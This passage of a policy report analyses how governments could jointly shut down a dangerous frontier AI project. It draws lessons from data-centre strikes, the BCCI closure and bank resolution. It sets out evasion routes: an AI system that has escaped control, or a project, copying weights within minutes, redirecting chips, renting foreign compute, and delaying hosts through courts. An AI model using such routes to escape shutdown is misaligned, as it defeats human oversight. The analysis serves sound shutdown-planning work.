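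W = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

The unit is the full-fleet hour, which is the work that all of the project's chips do in one hour. The table gives an example.

| Country | Share of compute | Halted after | Work done (full-fleet hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 hours | 0 |
| B | 20% | 24 hours | 4.8 |
| C | 10% | 72 hours | 7.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 12 |

The project gets the most work done in Country C, the smallest host, because that country acts so late. If Country C acted after 24 hours instead of 72, it would prevent 4.8 full-fleet hours of work, as much as the project does in Country B in total. If a host never acts, the work done there keeps growing.

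Now suppose Country A waits 24 hours, and joint planning gets Country C ready by then too. The whole fleet runs for 24 hours, so the total is 24 full-fleet hours, twice as many as before. If Country C still needs three days and the others wait for it, the total is 72. By this measure, a government that can act now should never wait, whatever the others do.

Acting together is therefore better only if early action gives the project a useful warning. If the warning lets the project do E additional full-fleet hours of work, then waiting until hour T is better when

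E > T − W

In the example, the warning would have to be worth more than 12 full-fleet hours.

The formula assumes that work is proportional to compute and that the sites don't depend on each other. If the servers that coordinate the project are in Country A, shutting them down may also stop the other sites, which would make the true total lower.

### What a project could do with a warning

The project could benefit from the first closure without moving anything. Suppose only 30% of its chips did the dangerous research and the rest served customers. After the first closure, managers could cut off the customers and put every remaining chip on research. In the 12 full-fleet hours, the project could then do as much research as it normally does in 40 hours (12 / 0.3). If the governments had waited a day and acted together, it would have done only its usual 24 hours of research, so early action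 would have made matters worse, provided that the foreign sites had the model and data they needed. Early action would still be better if research normally took up more than half of the fleet.

The project could also move work to rented chips in a country outside the plan. If it rented a fifth of its old fleet's capacity from hour 12 to hour 72, it would gain as much computing as the full fleet did in 12 hours, which would cancel the advantage of acting early. But a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 1, and few companies could rent that much at half a day's notice.

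The developer's lawyers might gain it more time than its engineers could. After seeing Country A act, the developer could ask a judge in Country C to block the order there before officials carry it out. Five more days of delay in Country C would add 12 full-fleet hours. The developer could also sue after a simultaneous shutdown, but its machines would be off while the judges considered the case. Lobbying could also delay the countries that have yet to act. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already do against regulation, and those countries' governments would be the obvious targets.

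A warning is less of a risk if the developer intends to comply. Anthropic had about nine hours' warning before its models went offline in June, and no public account suggests that it used the time to move weights out of the government's reach. This is only modest evidence, because the government was trying to end access rather than take the models. Even if management intends to comply in an emergency, a single employee with the right passwords could act on the warning, and so could an AI system that had escaped the company's control.

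### Copying the weights

A model is much quicker to copy than a project is to move. One terabyte, roughly the size of the leading open models, is 8 trillion bits. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second transfers it in

8,000 gigabits / 100 gigabits per second = 80 seconds

Copying a one-terabyte model to another site takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. A closed frontier model may be larger, but even ten terabytes would take only about 13 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Governments that acted within the same hour could still be too late to stop someone determined to make a copy. Limiting a site's outgoing traffic beforehand might do more good, since one terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second.

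A copy of the model's weights may be abroad before anyone plans a shutdown. A foreign data center that serves customers usually needs the weights to run the model, and companies have reason to keep backups far from the original in case of fire or flood. If one of those copies is in a country outside the plan, the shutdown will miss it even if all the participating countries act at once. This weakens Premise 4, because a project that already has copies abroad gains little from the chance to make another. The project would still need chips to run the copies, and chips are harder to get quickly than another copy.

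Waiting is also risky. A system that could copy itself after the first closure could do so during the day governments spend preparing, when all its chips are still on. Each official who learns of the plan might leak it. Waiting is therefore safer only if the system is more likely to copy itself after a visible closure than during an extra day of normal operation.

### How much compute is enough

By Barnett's figures, training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips but inference takes only a few, which suggests that the limit on residual compute would be far lower for preventing inference than for preventing training. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, Country C's 10% would be 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than Barnett's higher figure for training. Governments would have to halt over 99.4% of the fleet to get below 10,000, and practically all of it to stop every copy from running.

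A training run usually takes weeks or months. A host country that acts three days late might let the project finish a run that was almost complete, but wouldn't give it time for a new one. The project could, however, put an existing model to work at once. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. If governments left the project enough chips to run such a model, but too few to train another, it might therefore still make progress.

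The limit for training also falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take roughly 170 to 3,300 in a year. If governments agreed in advance on how much residual compute they could tolerate, they would have to revise the figure often.

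Inference needs few chips, which would matter less if governments could verify that nobody still had the weights. According to Barnett, even tamper-proof records of the whole training process would not prove this, because someone could extract the weights through a side channel, by measuring physical traces such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, Barnett recommends at least monitoring the developer's inference and watching for stolen weights, but warns that someone may have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

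### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. The attacks partially halted Amazon's data centers, with no warning to its customers.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate data centers that are meant to back each other up. Iran's strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans rely on the other zones in the region, so they failed when several were lost at once. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*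 that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

Customers had to move their work elsewhere. On March 2 the software company Red Hat, which runs a service on Amazon's cloud, advised its customers to recover from remote backups into other Amazon regions, "ideally in Europe", according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026). Amazon also recommended moving out of the conflict area. It warned that the physical damage would prolong recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

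The outage had not ended six months later. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to its notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. But most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

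Most customers moved without advance notice because they had copies of their data elsewhere or could still make them. The strikes permanently destroyed the work only of customers whose data was stored solely at the sites that were hit. A frontier project would probably be among the better prepared, since it has many copies of its weights. Surprise alone may therefore achieve less than Premise 4 suggests, and a coordinated shutdown would also have to keep the project from resuming elsewhere.

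An AI project trying to escape a shutdown would face two obstacles that these customers did not. Amazon was helping them to move, whereas governments would order cloud companies to refuse the project. The project would also need large numbers of AI chips, while a bank can run its payments on ordinary servers. Justin Copie, head of the Amazon partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI inference capacity is. But RUSI notes that the large cloud companies don't disclose who their customers are or where they run their work, so other governments might struggle to locate a project that did find chips elsewhere.

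### How fast the remainder could improve

Critics of Premise 2 can reply that a small remainder is harmless if AI improves slowly, since even a frontier project working normally gets little done in 12 hours. The best recent measurements of the pace of improvement come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

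The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Its main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

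METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The recent figure seems fairly robust. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

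At this pace, the choice between acting early and acting together hardly affects how much the model improves. If improvement is proportional to compute, 12 full-fleet hours raise a 27-hour horizon by about five minutes, and 24 raise it by about ten. The project would have to work about 300 times as fast as before to make what used to be five months of progress in 12 full-fleet hours, and the top of METR's plausible range is three times as fast.

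Some evidence suggests that real research is moving more slowly than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, with data from OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. If people still have to make the important research decisions, a few extra hours of computing matter even less.

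The reply is convincing for today's systems, but governments are planning for an emergency involving a much faster one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They say METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. A forecast that changes so quickly is a poor basis for a date, but it is also a reason not to assume the present pace will last.

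Faster progress could give a government with most of the compute in its territory more reason to act at once. If research moved 50 times as fast as it used to, the staggered shutdown would allow 25 days of progress at the old pace, while waiting a day to act together would allow 50. Waiting could still be better if the government expected the project to use the warning from the first shutdown to copy the model, redirect its remaining chips or delay the other governments.

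## The closure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991

Bank regulators have faced a similar choice between acting early and acting together. On July 5, 1991, authorities in several countries moved against the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries. This is the closest precedent for many governments acting against one company on one day. The authorities surprised the bank's owner, but some of them had distrusted BCCI since the 1970s.

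### A bank without a main regulator

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, BCCI S.A. in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands, and managers ran most of the business from London. *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (BIS, 1992), a study by banking supervisors, counts 47 branches of the Luxembourg bank, 63 of the Cayman bank and 255 offices of other subsidiaries and affiliates.

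Each government involved could regard BCCI as someone else's responsibility. Luxembourg law exempted holding companies from supervision, and 98% of the group's business was outside the country. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by leaving them alone. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank and at the time also its bank regulator, treated BCCI as a foreign bank. For years BCCI also had one auditor for Luxembourg and another for the Caymans. *The BCCI Affair* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), a report by two US senators, concluded that BCCI had chosen this structure to avoid regulation.

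In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI form a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England its lead regulator, but the Bank discouraged the idea. That December the Bank's examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices. One official concluded that the real head office was there, and proposed giving BCCI better status in Britain if it moved the head office elsewhere.

Luxembourg then pressed for a "college of regulators", in which officials from several countries would supervise BCCI together. It first met in April 1988. Members could share what they knew and question BCCI's managers and auditors, but none accepted responsibility for the whole bank, and each could close an office only under its own country's law. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of Kerry and Brown's report, members discussed BCCI's very large loans at the first meeting but did not ask for a timetable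 to reduce them. In 1989 the auditors told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest, but the Luxembourg and British regulators still did not ask for any particular remedy.

No American regulator belonged to the college at first. Swaleh Naqvi, then a senior BCCI executive, opposed enlarging it, saying a bigger group would be unmanageable. He had another reason to keep the Americans out, because they would have learned from some of the loans that BCCI secretly controlled First American, a bank in Washington.

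### From suspicion to agreement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1976 | New York's bank regulator, John Heimann, stops BCCI from buying a bank there through a front man |
| 1978 | The Bank of England bars BCCI from opening more British branches |
| October 1988 | US prosecutors charge BCCI with laundering drug money |
| April 18, 1990 | The auditor Price Waterhouse tells the Bank of England that some BCCI transactions were "false and deceitful" |
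| October 3, 1990 | Price Waterhouse reports many more bad loans and possible collusion between managers and customers |
| December 10, 1990 | A Federal Reserve examiner reads the October report in London, after a tip from the New York district attorney |
| March 1991 | The Federal Reserve orders BCCI to leave the United States; the Bank of England commissions a formal investigation |
| June 22, 1991 | Price Waterhouse delivers its draft report, which describes fraud on a large scale |
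| July 5, 1991 | Authorities close BCCI in its main jurisdictions |

The April 1990 report could have led to BCCI's closure, but the Bank of England and the Luxembourg regulator supported a rescue. Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family spent $1.2 billion on BCCI shares, which raised their stake to 77%, and promised to cover its losses. Price Waterhouse approved the accounts for another year, and nobody told the depositors what the auditors had found. With the Bank of England's approval, BCCI moved its headquarters, senior officers and records from London to Abu Dhabi.

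The Bank of England's governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, later told members of Parliament that the evidence at that point showed individual frauds, but not fraud throughout BCCI. He said a hint of official doubt would be "the kiss of death" for any bank. Once the Bank of England had decided to keep BCCI open, it therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet.

The regulators also needed money from BCCI's owner, Abu Dhabi. The Bank of England wanted Abu Dhabi to cover the shortfall in BCCI's accounts. The Federal Reserve wanted it to support First American, and Abu Dhabi eventually paid about $190 million to do so. In the spring of 1991, regulators were still discussing a plan to split BCCI into three banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong.

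The Bank of England gave up on the rescue because of the June report. In Kerry and Brown's view, it also did so because the New York district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, was weeks from indicting BCCI. After an indictment, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money, and BCCI would have collapsed anyway. The Bank agreed to close BCCI only when it had almost no other option.

### From agreement to action

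After receiving the June report, the Bank of England consulted some of BCCI's other regulators, and they decided to act jointly. They told the Federal Reserve, which briefed other American agencies and sent senior officials to a special unit in London that coordinated the closure, according to testimony by Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*.

On July 5 each authority used its own legal procedure:

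- Luxembourg's regulator asked a court to suspend BCCI S.A.'s payments. The suspension took effect as soon as the company received notice.
- The Bank of England asked a British court to wind up BCCI S.A., and the court appointed provisional liquidators.
- The governor of the Cayman Islands appointed a receiver to take control of BCCI Overseas.
- State regulators in New York and California took possession of BCCI's last two American offices.

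Luxembourg's regulator told the authorities in every other country with a BCCI S.A. branch what had happened and asked them to take consistent action. The governments shared no law for closing a bank, but the most important ones each had a procedure that worked within a day. The BIS study advises supervisors to check in advance that they could quickly close a foreign bank's local offices if its home regulator asked.

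The Bank of England scheduled its announcement for 1 p.m. in London, which was 8 p.m. in Hong Kong and 8 a.m. in New York. Banks in Asia had closed for the day and those in New York had not yet opened, but Europe was in the middle of a working day. Anyone who had paid BCCI yen or pounds that morning in exchange for dollars due in New York that afternoon might never receive them.

Herstatt risk, named after a German bank that failed in 1974, is the risk that one bank pays its side of a currency trade and the other fails before paying in return. A few banks lost money this way when BCCI closed, and the BIS study says the amounts "were not minor". The study recommends closing a bank outside business hours where possible, but accepts that urgency or local law may prevent it.

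### Hong Kong's weekend

Hong Kong had only a few days' warning. BCCI's subsidiary there was a separate local company with about HK$11 billion in deposits. The banking commissioner, David Carse, raised the group's problems with the Financial Secretary on July 3, according to the Commissioner of Banking's July 5 memo, *Bank of Credit and Commerce Hong Kong Limited* (1991). Carse could not legally take control of the bank until the Financial Secretary declared that intervention was in the public interest. The Financial Secretary did so on July 5, but in its letter, the Financial Secretary's Office (1991) still expected BCCI S.A. to announce a voluntary liquidation.

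Officials in Hong Kong had understood that the other regulators would wait a week or more. At 6 p.m. on July 5 they learned that the announcement would come in two hours. They telephoned the Bank of England to ask for a delay or for wording that made it clearer that the Hong Kong bank was not involved, but got neither.

Carse believed that the local bank was sound, so he let it open on Saturday but told it not to repay deposits early or expand its lending. One of his officials flew to Abu Dhabi that weekend to ask for a firmer promise of financial support, according to Hong Kong's Monetary Affairs Branch (1991). Abu Dhabi gave no clear commitment, and on Monday, July 8, Carse took control of the bank and ordered it not to open. Carse (1991) reported to the governor that a court had appointed a provisional liquidator on July 17.

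Other countries also acted unevenly. According to Corrigan and colleagues, 18 countries had closed or restricted BCCI's operations by July 6, and 44 had closed its offices by July 29. BCCI operated in 69 countries, so about a quarter acted within a day or so and nearly two thirds within 24 days. Some countries then chose to sell their part of the bank. The Los Angeles Times' *Court OKs Sale of BCCI Subsidiary in Hong Kong* (1991) reported that Kenya's branch had found a buyer in August and that a Hong Kong court had approved a sale in September.

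### Keeping the owner in the dark

Two days before the closure, Abu Dhabi sent the British and Luxembourg regulators its latest rescue plan. The regulators gave Abu Dhabi no effective warning that they were about to close the bank. Lord Justice Bingham concluded in the British government's inquiry that this was not wrong, according to extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992). He wrote that the Bank of England's overriding duty was to depositors, and that it could not put diplomatic or personal considerations first.

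Secrecy also had a practical purpose. The BIS study notes that people connected with a failing bank could gain an unfair advantage if they learned of its closure before others. Abu Dhabi was BCCI's main owner and largest depositor, so with notice it could have withdrawn money that the other depositors needed.

However, the secrecy damaged cooperation with Abu Dhabi. Bingham acknowledged that it aroused "deep anger and resentment". Abu Dhabi had committed nearly $4 billion to keeping BCCI open, according to *Abu Dhabi*, another chapter of Kerry and Brown's report, and had made its last payment to First American only days earlier. On July 16 its government obtained a court order to seize the promissory notes it had given BCCI, with a face value of about $3 billion. Court officers locked them in a safe, out of the liquidators' reach. Abu Dhabi also ended the Federal Reserve's limited access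 to BCCI's records, and for more than a year it kept American investigators away from the records and from at least 18 BCCI officers held in Abu Dhabi.

A warning might not have prevented all of this. Abu Dhabi had already let Naqvi keep about 6,000 files that the auditors didn't know about, and it had never given the Federal Reserve free access to the records. Abu Dhabi could obstruct the investigators mainly because BCCI had moved its files and officers there in 1990. Kerry and Brown called the Bank of England's decision to allow that move a costly and probably irretrievable error.

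### The two inquiries and the replies

Bingham considered closing BCCI an appropriate course, though not the only possible one. His main criticisms concerned the years before the closure. He found that the Bank of England had exaggerated the legal conditions for acting, relied too much on the auditors and failed to pursue leads. In early 1990 Price Waterhouse twice took its doubts to Roger Barnes, the Bank's head of banking supervision, who did not pass them on to the board that advised the Bank on supervision. Bingham also blamed Price Waterhouse for not speaking plainly enough, and Abu Dhabi for not disclosing what it knew.

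Kerry and Brown were harsher, writing that from April 1990 the Bank of England had "inadvertently become partner to a cover-up". It had also withheld information from the Federal Reserve about BCCI's loans on First American's shares, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. They praised the investigation once it began, but noted that the Federal Reserve never sought to close BCCI worldwide, even after it understood the fraud.

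Prime Minister John Major blamed the collapse on fraud and denied that poor regulation had caused it, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI* (1993). In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1992), the Treasury minister Anthony Nelson argued that closing BCCI earlier might have hurt more people. Its assets had fallen from $23.5 billion to $16 billion by the time it closed. But the regulators already had written evidence of fraud in April 1990, and closing the bank then would have protected anyone who deposited money later.

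The Federal Reserve defended its 1981 approval of First American's sale by saying that the law did not let it act on suspicion or rumor. It had asked the investors whether BCCI was behind the purchase, checked their finances and consulted the CIA, and found no evidence that they were lying.

The British government accepted all of Bingham's recommendations, including a duty on auditors to report relevant information to the Bank of England. It also promised to make clear that the Bank of England could refuse banking groups whose structure hid how they did business. In 1991 Congress barred foreign banks from entering the United States unless a home regulator supervised the whole group. Rules for winding down a failing global bank came later.

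### Comparison with an AI project

BCCI's regulators took far longer to agree to close the bank than to close it. Price Waterhouse first reported fraud in writing 430 days before its June 1991 draft report, and the regulators closed the bank 13 days after that draft. Measured from the Bank of England's restrictions in 1978, the delay before the draft was about 13 years. Better plans for carrying out the closure could have saved at most two weeks, although even two weeks might be too long in an AI emergency.

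The regulators' reasons for delay could also apply to an AI project. Leigh-Pemberton distinguished individual frauds from a fraudulent bank, and officials might similarly have evidence of several dangerous incidents but disagree about whether the whole system is dangerous. A government that depends on the developer's investment might also prefer repairing the system to shutting it down.

The days after the closure are a less reliable guide to shutting down an AI project. BCCI could not survive without its licenses, its accounts at other banks and its customers' trust, and it lost them almost at once. Kerry and Brown write that the closure had "effectively" obliterated the bank within hours, although most host countries had yet to act. Even the Hong Kong subsidiary, which its regulator thought sound, opened for only one more day. A foreign data center with a copy of a model could keep running,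 so a three-week delay by its host country could matter far more than it did with BCCI.

Model weights resemble BCCI's records more than its accounts. Regulators could freeze the accounts on the day of the closure, but the records had been in Abu Dhabi for over a year, and a London court could not force their return.

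## Winding down a global bank across borders

The regulators who closed BCCI wanted to end its business, but when a larger bank fails, governments usually want most of its business to survive, because households and companies would otherwise lose access to payments and credit. In a planned process called resolution, public authorities keep the bank's vital services running and make shareholders and creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. An AI shutdown has nearly the opposite aim, but bank resolution is a rare case of governments preparing for years to act together on one company within days.

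National authorities have to act together to wind down a global bank because it is a group of companies under many laws. A foreign branch belongs to the parent, but a foreign subsidiary is a separate company, and the host country winds it up under its own law. No international insolvency law covers financial firms. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, describes two approaches to a failed bank with foreign branches in its *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). Under the universal approach, the home authority decides for all the branches, as far as foreign law allows. Under the territorial approach, each country handles the part of the bank within its borders and usually keeps local assets for local creditors, which supervisors call ring-fencing. In the 2008 crisis, governments mostly ring-fenced, even where they had agreed otherwise.

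### Lehman Brothers and Fortis

The New York investment bank Lehman Brothers had 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries when it failed in September 2008. Its staff could make a trade in one company and record it in another, so its lines of business did not match the companies that courts had to wind up. The parent managed the group's cash, so when it filed for bankruptcy, the London company lost its funding and became insolvent too. The US brokerage briefly avoided bankruptcy because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it money, and Barclays bought part of it. Separate insolvency proceedings began in at least nine other jurisdictions, including Japan, Germany and Hong Kong. Each insolvency official owed a duty to the creditors of one company, which discouraged sharing information with the other officials. The Basel Committee calls the coordination between them "limited, at best".

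Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, ran out of funding in the last week of September 2008. The Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses. The Belgian government took almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. In December a Brussels court suspended that sale because the shareholders had not voted on it, and the sale did not close until May 2009. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had shared information for years, yet they disagreed about the bank's condition and how urgent the problem was.

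Governments could avoid a split along national lines. That same autumn, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed the borrowing of another bank, Dexia, and divided the cost 60.5%, 36.5% and 3%, roughly in line with their institutions' shares in the bank. Host countries also sometimes acted before the home state. British authorities put the British subsidiary of Iceland's Kaupthing into administration on October 8, a day before Iceland took control of the parent.

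### The arrangements built since 2008

The main international standard is the Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The FSB coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. The first version, which it adopted in October 2011, lists twelve features that every country's resolution law should have.

Each of the largest banks has a crisis management group, in which the home authority and the main host authorities meet in normal times and in crises. A cooperation agreement sets out who does what and what information they share. The authorities also prepare a resolution plan, often called a living will, and regularly assess whether it would work.

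For many of these banks, the plan uses a single point of entry, meaning the home authority acts only on the parent company. Suppose a foreign subsidiary loses $10 billion. The parent cancels $10 billion that the subsidiary owes it, which moves the loss to the parent. The home authority then wipes out the parent's shareholders and turns its bonds into new shares, a step known as bail-in. The subsidiary stays solvent, so the host country has no reason to close it or seize its assets.

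The bank's trading partners could still ruin the plan, because their contracts often let them cancel when authorities intervene. If thousands did so at once, little would be left to rescue. The bank's home country can pass a law that imposes a short delay on these rights, called a stay, but a foreign court might not apply it to a contract under foreign law. If the contract itself contains the delay, the foreign court only has to enforce what the parties agreed. In 2010 the Basel Committee recommended giving authorities the legal power to impose a stay and encouraging industry groups to develop standard contract terms.

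### A resolution weekend

Authorities prefer to act on weekends, when markets are closed. In March 2023, they had 52 hours between the close of trading in New York on Friday and the opening in Tokyo on Monday. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the plan for the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which the table follows. FINMA is the Swiss financial regulator. The FSB gives only the day for the main steps, so the hours are estimates based on when markets open and close.

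| Time in Zurich | Hours since New York closed | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 p.m. | 0 | Trading ends for the week. FINMA already has a recent valuation of the bank |
| Saturday morning | About 12 | FINMA sends near-final legal documents to the host authorities |
| Saturday and Sunday | 12 to 40 | Hosts prepare to recognize the Swiss order; the Swiss National Bank prepares to lend up to 100 billion francs |
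| Sunday | 40 to 45 | FINMA finds that the bank can't survive and signs the order. Shareholders lose everything, bonds become shares and new managers take over |
| Sunday evening | 45 to 52 | Authorities make the announcement and brief Asian supervisors |
| Monday, 1 a.m. | 52 | Tokyo opens |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 60 | The bank reopens in Zurich with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets |

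The weekend came at the end of preparations FINMA had begun the previous summer. At first, FINMA would have needed seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, but it eventually reduced this to five.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse was the first global systemically important bank to face imminent resolution, according to the Swiss Expert Group on Banking Stability. In October 2022 its clients withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, brought the crisis management group into its planning and in November invited two more American regulators to join. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission, took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the terms. FINMA valued the bank twice and gave the other authorities English translations of the draft order. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*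 (2023) reported that the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning months before its rescue.

A second run began on Wednesday, March 15. By Sunday the host authorities had confirmed they were ready for the resolution, and FINMA says it would have ordered it that day if Credit Suisse had not found a buyer. Its rival UBS agreed to take it over for 3 billion francs in shares. The Swiss government used an emergency decree to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. It also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion, a guarantee that UBS gave up in August.

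FINMA (2023) said the authorities had judged a takeover of Credit Suisse to be faster and less risky. The FSB lists some of the likely worries: turning more than 50 billion francs of bonds into capital might have alarmed investors, and customers might not have trusted the bank even with new capital. According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank.

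The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative. That verdict is generous, since the FSB wrote the framework itself and nobody knows whether the alternative would have stopped the run. The FSB also recommended more rehearsals of decisions, better contact with authorities outside the core group and more work on the legal problems of cross-border bail-ins. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse. It found that the authorities had not shared information well enough but credited them with preventing a global financial crisis, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024).

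Zhang (2026) is more skeptical about the American bank failures of the same month, writing that "nobody seemed to bother with either living wills or orderly resolution". The FSB's milder account is that American authorities did use existing powers to resolve the failed banks, but had little planning information about them. FX News Group's *UBS's recovery and emergency plans to be revised* reported that the Swiss regulator FINMA has since suspended its approval of UBS's emergency plans because the takeover created new obstacles to winding the bank down.

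The Swiss had about eight months, a finished plan and willing partners, but chose a merger instead at the last moment. A home government with an AI shutdown plan might do the same. The closest equivalent of the merger would be to leave the system running under the control of another company or the government itself, regardless of what the host states had prepared.

### The same arrangements for an AI developer

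Most parts of bank resolution have a plausible equivalent for a frontier project.

| For a global bank | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Resolution plan | A written shutdown plan that lists every site, chip owner, power source and known copy of the weights, and the order in which to stop the sites |
| Home authority in charge | A named lead authority, probably in the home state |
| Crisis management group | A standing group of regulators from the host states |
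| Cooperation agreement | Rules on sharing evidence about the model and on who contacts which operator |
| Recognition of foreign orders | A draft local order that each host can sign once the lead authority acts |
| Single point of entry | One order to headquarters, with closure of the sites as a fallback |
| Contractual stay | A clause in data center leases that obliges the owner to halt the project when the lead authority says so |

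The last row could be especially useful where a foreign company owns the site. The owner would be carrying out its own contract rather than obeying a foreign government, so the lead authority would depend less on local courts recognizing its orders. The host country could still forbid the owner to comply.

A shutdown is simpler than a bank resolution in some ways. Officials don't have to value the company, find a buyer or persuade customers to stay. Ring-fencing a bank's assets in each country destroys value, but in a shutdown each host country is supposed to take control of the data centers on its soil. A shutdown also needs no public money to keep the company alive, and the Basel Committee considers the lack of an agreed way to share costs a basic reason why countries acted separately in 2008. Closing the headquarters may achieve less, though, because a foreign data center may not depend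 on it the way Lehman's London company depended on cash from New York.

### Critical services, powers and time

A shutdown plan would still have to protect some services. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes financial firms that depend on AI they can't replace for services they are obliged to keep running. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warned that shutting down a frontier model could lead to deaths in certain industries. The plan would need a list of critical users and a fallback for each. One option in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is to move these users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help only if it is safe and can run on chips that the dangerous system cannot reach.

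AI regulators also have much weaker powers. FINMA could require Credit Suisse to produce figures for a valuation, and the bank could not have reopened without a license and probably not without central bank loans. An AI developer can keep its chips running without either. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI surveyed in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none of those in force covers the chips or their power supply. Many of the general emergency laws described earlier do apply to data centers, but the officials who hold those powers don't supervise AI developers day to day and may know little about them.

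A bank's living will can set a level of capital or cash at which authorities should prepare to act. No comparable number exists for an AI system about to escape control, and better data would not remove this measurement problem. As Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, an AI system's capability, unlike a bank's capital, does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check.

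A weekend may also be too long. Bank regulators gain time when the markets close, but a data center keeps running all weekend. If AI research ran 50 times as fast as it used to, a 52-hour weekend would produce about 108 days of progress at the old pace, and FINMA's five days of readiness would produce 250. At twice the old pace, roughly what METR measured at Anthropic, the weekend would produce a little over four days of progress. The bank timetable would probably be fast enough for today's systems, but not for the emergency assumed in the case for a coordinated shutdown. Officials could save most of that time by keeping the orders drafted and the list of sites current.

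### Published proposals

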